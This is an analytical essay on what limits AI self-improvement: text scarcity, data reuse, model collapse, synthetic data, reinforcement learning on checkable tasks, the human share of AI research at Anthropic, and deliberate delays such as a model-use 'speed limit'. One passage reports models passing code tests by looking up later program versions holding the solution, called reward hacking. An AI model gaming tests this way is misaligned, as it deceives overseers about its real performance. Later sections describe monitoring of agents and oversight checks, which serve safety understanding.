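Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text people have put on the public web, later updating the figures to 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages and the average page at about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or about 1,750 tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they arrived at a central estimate of 510 trillion tokens in total, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

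They judged that only 10 to 40 per cent of web text was worth using, even after removing duplicates. But they assumed that training on good text more than once could make it worth up to five times as much. After both adjustments, the stock was equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that a single training run would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. This would happen about a year earlier if companies trained on more text than they would under the rule, as they often do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

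The datasets used in published training runs have since grown more slowly. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, while DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model on 33 trillion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The token count grew about 1.5-fold a year between the two. Starting from 33 trillion, a company would reach 400 trillion around 2029 at the old pace and around 2032 at the newer one.

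The companies with the most compute don't publish their token counts, and they may be much closer to the limit. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that leading models use up to 100 times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. At 100 times the recommended ratio, a run with Grok 4's compute would need about 410 trillion tokens, which is ten times as much text as it would need at the recommended ratio and equal to the whole estimated stock.

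Other sources of human text are hard to use. Social media platforms and messaging apps may each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but training on private messages would violate people's privacy, and all this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

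### Using the same text again

Companies can also train on the same text several times. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as training on fresh text. In their formula, further passes eventually add nothing but never do harm. Later experiments found that too many passes make a model worse at predicting new text, because it fits the details of its training text too closely.

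In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how quickly text loses value when a model trains on it repeatedly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on fresh or repeated text, then calculated how much fresh text would have given the same improvement as the repeats. On the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average repeated token fell to half the worth of a fresh one after four or five passes at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300.

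The larger the model, the fewer times it can usefully train on the same text. In another set of runs, the best number of passes over the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. A fixed set of text therefore limits how much compute is useful for training. With 500 million different tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Using more compute than that, for either a larger model or more passes, makes the model worse. Doubling the amount of text raises the useful amount of compute almost fourfold.

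Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for repetition to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Its simplest version is:

extra loss = P × R × N/U

R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens and P is a constant. A fuller version of the formula can be used to choose the model size and number of passes when text is scarce. For 500 million different tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the original formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, while the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the first model's uncertainty about each token was equivalent to choosing between 20 equally likely options, and the second's to choosing between 18.

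Strengthening weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a model's parameters small, cut the repetition penalty by about 70 per cent. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) describes another promising use of spare compute, training several models and combining their predictions. None of the models in the two repetition studies was much larger than 2 billion parameters, so the best number of passes for a leading model could be quite different.

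### Model collapse

AI systems can write training text themselves. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. But when each model learns from the output of the one before, the text can become less varied and less realistic with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues described this process, called model collapse, in 2024.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's training documents covers a rare disease, and the model writes 1,000 new documents, each with the same one-in-1,000 chance of covering it. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them does. If that happens and the next model learns only from those documents, it never learns about the disease, and neither does any later model trained the same way. Other rare subjects disappear in the same way, while each model's mistakes become part of the next one's training text.

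A simple calculation shows how quickly variety can disappear. If you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and keep repeating the process, the variance (how spread out the numbers are) tends to shrink. The standard fit underestimates it by 1 per cent on average in each round, so an average of about 37 per cent of the original variance is left after 100 rounds, and less than 1 per cent after 500.

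Much less variance is lost over many rounds if each new batch is added to the earlier numbers instead of replacing them. The average loss is 1 per cent in the first round, a quarter of 1 per cent in the second, a ninth of 1 per cent in the third, and so on. Even infinitely many rounds would remove only about 1.6 per cent in total.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in 2024 when they trained models on the models' own output. Errors kept growing when synthetic data replaced the real data, but stayed limited when the researchers added it to the real data. Model collapse is therefore mainly a danger for companies that discard human text or can no longer tell which text people wrote. Developers already try to separate human text from machine-generated text. For V4, DeepSeek removed mass-produced, automatically generated pages from its web text, The Decoder reports.

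### Synthetic text that helps

Keeping the human text prevents most of the damage, but synthetic text is useful only if it adds something, such as a clearer explanation or a worked solution. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages.

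*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the AI company PleIAs and several universities, describes small models trained entirely on synthetic text. The researchers started with passages from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. One AI model wrote questions about each passage in a range of styles, and another wrote reasoning and answers with access to the passage. For a fifth of the questions, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or admit uncertainty, so that the trained models wouldn't learn to answer everything confidently.

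The process produced almost 80 billion tokens. A 600-million-parameter model trained on them scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two similar models trained with the same compute, one on English Wikipedia and the other on filtered PDF documents. On open-ended tests, it scored 11 to 14 points higher. The Wikipedia model had to go through its text about 17 times, so repetition may explain part of its low score.

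These are the developers' own results, and the synthetic text came from models that had learned the task from a much stronger AI system. This is a good way to make a small model cheaply, but the experiment didn't test whether a model can write text that makes the next model better than itself, as a feedback loop requires.

### Practice with checkable results

A model can surpass its teachers if it can try many approaches and find out which ones work. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets it do this by having a program check each attempt.

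For example, suppose 16 of 64 attempts at a programming problem pass the tests, for an average score of 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training makes each successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each failed attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The company needs only the problem and the tests, because the model's own attempts become the training data. If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

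The problems therefore have to be hard but not impossible. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at firms that build training tasks. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 per cent of its attempts at a task. At a 2 per cent success rate, 64 attempts have a 73 per cent chance of including a success, compared with 6 per cent at a 0.1 per cent success rate. Once a model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, a company may drop the task, so companies need a continuing supply of harder tasks as models improve.

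Mathematics, code and games suit this method because a program can easily check the result. Many mathematics problems have a single correct answer, code can be run against tests, and the rules of a game determine who has won. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned entirely from synthetic geometry problems.

A business plan can't be checked with tests the way code can. A company can have another model grade the plan against a list of criteria, but then training rewards whatever the grader overrates. Tests for code also have weaknesses, and some models passed them by looking up later versions of the same program, which already contained the solution. Exploiting flaws in a grader or test is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named it as their main concern about quality.

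### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Training on mathematics and code would do much more to relieve a data shortage if it also improved work that no program can grade. The evidence that it does is limited. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities.

Companies also train their models separately for different kinds of work. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, code, following instructions and carrying out tasks as an agent, each with rewards designed for its field. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. Other companies buy copies of office software so that their models can practise filing expenses or updating customer records. Companies evidently don't expect practice in mathematics and code to be enough, though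 direct practice may just be quicker than waiting for skills to carry over.

That practice is expensive to build. The table gives prices reported in Barber and Denain's interviews and in SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*.

| Training material | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
| A working copy of a website | about $20,000 |
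| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

OpenAI has bought hundreds of the website copies, according to SemiAnalysis. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year, which would pay for a million tasks at $1,000 each. That spending is small compared with what leading companies spend on research compute.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that each task uses about $2,400 of compute, assuming 64 attempts at $7.50 each, repeated in five training runs. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in persuading companies to pay more for them. But its narrow argument is sound, because a company that saves $500 on a badly made task may waste several times as much in compute.

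Quality control may be a bigger constraint than money. Builders of training tasks said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. If AI systems could write reliable tasks, each model could help produce the training material for the next. But one researcher at an AI company complained that people use AI to build copies of websites that are too buggy to be useful.

### Better algorithms or better data?

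The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger training set that is much closer to the skills people test. Millidge argues from experience, without measurements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the usual measures of algorithmic progress include gains from better data, so they can't rule out his claim.

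He proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the gains came from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* ran this kind of experiment with public model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. It measured how much less compute each combination needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Saving in compute | Yearly rate |
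|---|---|---|
| Better training text | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Better model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

This supports Millidge, but only for small models. The largest runs used 50 million times less compute than Grok 4. Small models may benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity for anything else, and many advances in model design only help at large scale.

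If most progress has come from data, progress may be harder to sustain. Most of the newer text collections in the experiment were better selections from the same web pages, and the gains from selection are limited. But testing different selections is work that AI researchers could automate, so the feedback loop might speed up improvements in data before the best text runs out.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, offer evidence that progress also reduces the need for data. They used results from 231 models to separate progress that reduces the parameters needed for a given loss from progress that reduces the text needed. In every pair of models they compared, needing less text accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the algorithmic contribution. In the later conference version, they attribute all of it to using data more efficiently. Cunningham and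 colleagues cite this work for the view that data won't become a bottleneck.

Millidge could accept these figures. The formula counts any unexplained improvement as a gain in efficiency, so it can't show whether newer models learned more from each token or had better tokens to learn from. The distinction matters for forecasts because algorithms that learn more from each token let developers get more from the remaining text, while better selection offers gains that eventually run out. Ho and colleagues also measured loss on old collections of text, so their results may barely reflect the value of specialised data for mathematics or code.

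### Narrow and broad capabilities

A data shortage might affect some abilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI systems improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the wider economy. The software-only loop needs only the narrow ones. Much of the work of improving algorithms can be checked quickly, for example by testing whether a program runs faster, although human judgement of research quality is harder to turn into a score. Broad capabilities include many tasks with little training data and no reliable check.

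The next table uses invented numbers. The elasticity of narrow capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency stays at 0.8 through each tenfold gain in efficiency. For broad capability, it falls from 0.8 during the first tenfold gain to 0.4 during the second and 0.2 during the third, because data becomes scarce.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Narrow capability | Broad capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
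| 10 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 40 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 251 | 25 |

Both capabilities rise together at first, but narrow capability ends up ten times as high. Cunningham and colleagues show that broad capability therefore needs stronger software feedback to accelerate than algorithmic efficiency does. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates if the combined strength of the feedback is above 1. If the elasticity of broad capability halves with every tenfold gain in efficiency, it falls by about 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent gain, and the feedback strength would have to exceed 1.3 for broad capability to accelerate as well. At a strength of 1.2, AI systems would find better algorithms faster and faster while their progress on most other work slowed.

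The division is too simple, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Faster progress on checkable tasks would probably include much of mathematics and programming, which have economic value of their own, and some of it could spread to other work. Economic growth could also supply more data, but some of it would have to come from using AI in businesses or running real-world experiments, which takes longer than running a program's tests. If broad capabilities lagged in the meantime, AI companies would also have less new revenue to spend on chips. A shortage of data could therefore weaken the loop in which revenue buys more chips, even while the software-only loop kept accelerating.

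## Which parts of AI research still need people?

People at AI companies still make most of the decisions about what is worth doing. A program can check whether a piece of code runs faster, but not whether speeding it up was the best use of a month. If people can't make these decisions any faster, that will limit how quickly AI can improve AI, however many chips and automated researchers a company has.

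The table divides AI research into six stages. It relies mainly on Anthropic's descriptions of its own work in 2026, so the division may differ elsewhere.

| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | helps staff produce more ideas than they can pursue | decide which problems matter |
| Designing experiments | suggests next steps and sometimes designs whole series of experiments | set the goal and the measure of success |
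| Writing code | writes more than 80 per cent of the code | direct the work and review it |
| Running trials | matches or beats skilled people when the trial is well specified | decide which trials are worth the compute |
| Judging results | looks for bugs and scores results against a fixed measure | decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach |
| Deciding what to build | carries out the plan | set the direction |

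AI does best once somebody has set the goal. In the test where each new Claude model is given training code to speed up, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

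Claude has also become better at handling vague requests. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, its success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews from between August and October. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the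 most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much the remaining human work can slow everything down. Suppose a share s of the original working time stays at human speed, while AI does the rest k times as fast. Then:

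total speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If AI can't speed up a share s of the work, the total speed-up can't exceed 1/s, however fast AI does the rest. If AI instantly does 26 hours of a 100-hour project, the other 74 hours remain and the project goes 1.35 times as fast. If it instantly does 95 hours, five remain and the project goes 20 times as fast.

| Share of the original time that AI takes over | Total speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is instant |
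|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI is very fast, most of the speedup comes from automating the last few per cent of the work. Automating half the work can at most double the overall speed, while going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. Slow progress in a half-automated laboratory is therefore weak evidence that full automation would bring little.

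Amdahl's law also doesn't set a permanent limit on the speed-up. The maximum speed-up doubles each time s halves, so people limit it permanently only if some part of their work never shrinks.

The share s is measured against the time the work used to take, so it can't be read off a current timesheet. Suppose a researcher once spent five hours in every 100 choosing directions and judging results. If AI takes over everything else, she can spend all 100 hours on those two jobs and steer 20 times as many projects. Anthropic uses this reasoning to argue that progress would speed up even if Claude never became good at choosing directions, because people could spend most of their time on direction-setting, which takes up a single-digit percentage of the work.

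The calculation assumes that the staff whom AI frees from coding are as good at setting directions as the people who did it before. If a company's 100 researchers each spent 5 per cent of their time setting directions, that work took the equivalent of five full-time people. With all 100 doing it well full-time, the company could set directions for 20 times as much research, but if only 20 of them can do it well, the figure falls to four times as much.

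Something like Amdahl's law may explain a gap in METR's findings at Anthropic. Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving at only about twice the old pace. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. But METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence, because they came from quick, informal polls. A shortage of compute for experiments could also produce the gap, even if people were never the limit.

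### Weak links

Amdahl's law accounts only for the time each step takes, but a short step done badly can still ruin the result. Choosing a question might take one hour of a 100-hour project, and a bad choice wastes the other 99. Charles Jones, the economist behind the equation for research effort, describes such problems in terms of weak links. When a product depends on many tasks, the tasks done worst limit the whole, and improving the others helps less and less.

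Suppose a project succeeds only if all six stages in the first table go well, and each goes well 90 per cent of the time. The project then succeeds 53 per cent of the time. Making five of the stages perfect raises that to 90 per cent. But if the sixth stage goes well only half the time, perfecting the other five can't raise the success rate above 50 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's reasoning to the feedback loop. If AI agents can help with only some parts of research, perhaps because they lack taste, then each extra chip used to run them adds less as the number of chips per person rises. Scarce human judgement then limits research in the same way that scarce compute does when it restricts the number of experiments.

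The blogger technologik argues in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that when 95 per cent of a process is automated, the remaining 5 per cent can set the speed, whether it consists of taste, creativity or bureaucracy. But people can sometimes work around the slow part without speeding it up. In the essay's example, Indian drug companies in the 1990s got round the slow research of Western firms by inventing much cheaper ways to make medicines, although this took years of trial and of dealing with regulators.

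An AI system can make up for poor judgement by testing more ideas. If half of the questions a good researcher picks turn out to be worthwhile, but only a tenth of the AI system's do, the system can find just as many worthwhile questions by trying five times as many. This is practical when a trial takes minutes on a few chips, but it may be impossible when each test requires a large training run. A shortage of compute therefore makes human judgement more valuable, so limited compute and the need for human direction can reinforce each other as bounds on progress.

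### What Anthropic's 26 per cent means

The most detailed public figures on the division of labour between people and AI come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype presented in the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

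Anthropic rated its research and development work by examining Slack messages and other internal records. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude didn't reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

The 26 per cent is the share of work that Claude leads, not the share of time saved. People still spend time supervising that work, and AI also saves time on work it doesn't lead. The speed-up could therefore be lower or higher than the 1.35-fold that a 26 per cent time saving would give. The next table shows two invented cases, both with 26 per cent of the work at AL4, 64 per cent at AL3 and 10 per cent below that. It assumes that these are also shares of the original working time, which the index doesn't establish.

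| | Human time still needed at AL4 | At AL3 | Below AL3 | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light supervision, very useful collaboration | 20% of the original | 50% | 100% | 2.1-fold |
| Heavy supervision, less useful collaboration | 50% | 90% | 100% | 1.2-fold |

The same score on the index is therefore compatible with a total speed-up well above 1.35-fold or somewhat below it.

The share can also rise without people doing less work. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for work that otherwise wouldn't have been done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its earlier level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. If nobody would have spent those four years, the fixes greatly increased the amount of work Claude did without reducing the amount people did.

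Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. If the raters were always too generous by the same amount, the reported share would be too high, but the rise would still be real. A change in the rating model, or in what staff write down, could distort the rise too. The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent is large enough to suggest a real change in how the company works, but it doesn't show how much faster the company makes progress.

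The absence of any AL5 work is only limited reassurance. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Amdahl's law supports this objection, since AI could make research ten times faster while people still did a tenth of the original work.

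### Can AI complete a research project?

OpenAI's automated "research intern" often needs help even with the well-defined tasks it is meant for. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours required human intervention.

That figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed despite human help. The length of each intervention matters too. If a task that used to take a person six hours now needs only ten minutes of their time, they can handle 36 such tasks in the same six hours. If it needs two hours of their time, they can handle only three.

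In April 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious test, in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute.

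The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The comparison isn't quite fair to the people, since two researchers working normal hours would have spent about 80 hours on the problem, a tenth of the agents' total. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. But the experiment shows that AI can do much more than carry out instructions when a score measures its progress.

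Without such a score, the results have been worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

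Two projects are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. Still, this is a more demanding test of research ability than Anthropic's, because the agents had to satisfy experts and not just raise a number. The agents in both studies could do the engineering, but they did far better when people had already settled what would count as a good answer.

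### Small decisions during research

Anthropic has also tested Claude on smaller decisions, such as what to try next when a training run keeps crashing. Its staff took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on such problems, and found a moment in each where the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. They showed various Claude models only what had happened before the detour and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

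| Kind of moment | Number of moments | How often the judge preferred the model |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher took a detour | 129 | 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| The researcher made a strong move | 127 | about 20% |

The 64 per cent comes from the first set, which consists of moments where Anthropic's researchers went wrong, so it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. Anthropic acknowledges this, and used the second set to check that the judge didn't simply prefer Claude's suggestions. As a rough overall estimate, at the rates in the two rows, the judge would prefer Claude at least half the time only if more than two-thirds of all the moments were detours.

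The change between models is more informative than either percentage. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by 13 points in five months, from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the rise is suggestive but not conclusive.

A model could be useful here without having better judgement than people overall. If it could recognise when a researcher was about to take a detour, and intervene only then, the researcher would lose less time and still make the strong moves. The experiment didn't test whether Claude can distinguish upcoming detours from strong moves.

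Researchers also often find out within hours whether one of these decisions helped, but a decision about what a team should work on for the next year takes much longer to judge. Employees quoted by Anthropic still think people's main advantage is seeing the bigger picture beyond the task at hand.

### When checking takes longer than doing

As AI does more of the work, people have more to check. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. The extra code still needs review. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing code would need the whole working day to review eight times as much. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

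Anthropic now has Claude review code too, checking every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human reviewers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is impressive, but an engineer who relied on the tool alone would still have missed the rest.

The wider software industry shows a similar gap between writing code and releasing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. Under Amdahl's law, releases would rise by 30 per cent if coding had made up about 36 per cent of the original work and became 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changed.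 Review may explain the gap, but testing and planning also take time, and some of the extra code may have been of little value.

In research, the work of checking results can grow faster than the number of useful results. Suppose a project used to take 90 hours of experiments and ten hours of judging the results. If AI did the experiments instantly and the judging still took ten hours, the project would go ten times as fast. But if only one in five of the AI's plausible results was worth keeping, and each took a person ten hours to judge, finding a good one would take 50 hours and the project would go only twice as fast. AI systems that produced fewer false leads would then help more than systems that worked faster.

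Companies can reduce this burden by having people review only the most important cases. Anthropic already does this when monitoring its AI agents for dangerous behaviour, a kind of supervision that companies may want to keep for safety even when it slows the work. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and about 50 of them reach a person. The same approach would work for research results if software could pick out the important ones, but doing so takes some of the judgement that people are there to provide.

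People may also become worse at judging work they no longer do. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Someone who wrote the code or ran the experiment already knows much of what a reviewer has to find out. The time people need per result could therefore rise as AI takes over more of the work, although in Amdahl's law that time is fixed.

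### Will AI acquire research taste?

How much of the work people keep depends largely on whether AI can learn research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. If it can, people's share will keep shrinking. If it can't, a company can still give its best people more AI help, but it will eventually run out of such people.

Taste may remain a limit partly because good feedback on it is rare. A model can attempt a programming problem 64 times in an afternoon and learn from the tests, but a decision to spend two years on a new model design produces a single result, and nobody finds out what the rejected designs would have achieved. Similarly, technologik distinguishes exploiting an existing paradigm from creating a new one. Current systems are strong at the first, particularly where feedback is frequent and clear, but technologik is less sure that they will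 come up with "genuinely new abstractions". Anthropic also accepts that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more compute and data.

Nathan Lambert calls the current process "lossy self-improvement". In his view, AI models are becoming central to building their successors, but friction uses up part of each gain, so progress doesn't take off by itself. Human direction is one source of friction, and adding more agents doesn't remove it.

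Friction prevents acceleration only if it is large enough. Suppose every 1 per cent gain in capability would, without friction, lead to a 1.2 per cent gain in the next round. If friction removes a quarter of that, the next gain is 0.9 per cent and the feedback fades, but if it removes a tenth, the next gain is 1.08 per cent and the feedback still grows. Lambert's argument is a good reason not to treat a laboratory's heavy use of AI as proof of a runaway loop, but friction alone can't rule one out.

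Anthropic's main reply is that AI research rarely depends on great insights. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, AI without exceptional taste could automate most of the work that moves the field forward. The reply is convincing for the years between breakthroughs but weaker over a longer period, because returns within one approach eventually fall, and further progress would then depend on people finding the next approach.

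Anthropic also suggests that taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. These examples show that AI can learn skills that once seemed to need human intuition, but because they are all past successes, they don't show which of the remaining skills it will learn. The results on detours are more direct evidence, though only about small decisions.

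Research done by AI might also produce the feedback needed to train research taste. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A company that recorded its agents' proposals and the results could use this large dataset to train a model to predict which proposals would work. This should help most with small, quick experiments, and much less with ideas whose value appears only at large scale, as the transformer's largely did, because no company can afford thousands of full-scale examples.

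AI is therefore unlikely to develop taste all at once. It may soon be better than most researchers at choosing the next step in an investigation but remain worse than the best of them at choosing what to investigate. technologik expects a period in which researchers and AI agents together solve problems that neither could solve alone. A reader's comment on the essay raises the possibility that people who rely heavily on language models will instead gradually lose the ability to think of new approaches, leaving both people and AI refining old ones.

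Outsiders have little data for judging how soon the human share might shrink. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

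Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced. That would be a better measure of taste than the share of code or tasks, because 800 routine fixes would count for less than one new training method. Someone would still have to decide which advances mattered, and who deserved the credit for an advance when a researcher asked the question and Claude did the rest.

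## Could the loop be slowed by choice?

Even if AI systems could do every part of AI research, a company could still require people to approve the systems' work. People keep this kind of oversight for safety, even though the research could go ahead without it. Other human work is technically necessary because the research would go worse without it. The same task can serve both purposes. For example, an engineer reviewing an AI agent's code might look for bugs that would ruin an experiment and for signs that the agent has broken its rules.

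Better AI should reduce the work technically needed to improve AI, but human oversight shrinks only if people decide to relax it. Mandatory human approval could therefore be a step that never gets faster, which by Amdahl's law would limit the speed of the whole loop. But a company or government could drop the requirement overnight, whereas nobody can end a chip shortage that quickly.

### How checks lengthen a round

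A company can add checks at every stage. Before a training run, it can require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the planned system is safe enough. During the run, it can monitor what the model does. OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. After training, outside evaluators can test the model, and the company can restrict its own researchers' use of it.

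Limits on internal use affect the feedback loop most directly. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced what he called a speed limit. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei also proposed that a law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

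The table shows how many rounds of improvement would fit into a year if all research stopped during the wait.

| Length of a round without a wait | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 37 | 15 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Almost zero | no limit | 26 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A 14-day wait between rounds of improvement would make little difference while each round takes three months, but it would more than halve the number of rounds in a given period if each took ten days. Ord's theorem implies that the wait would also rule out infinite growth by a finite date, though growth could still accelerate.

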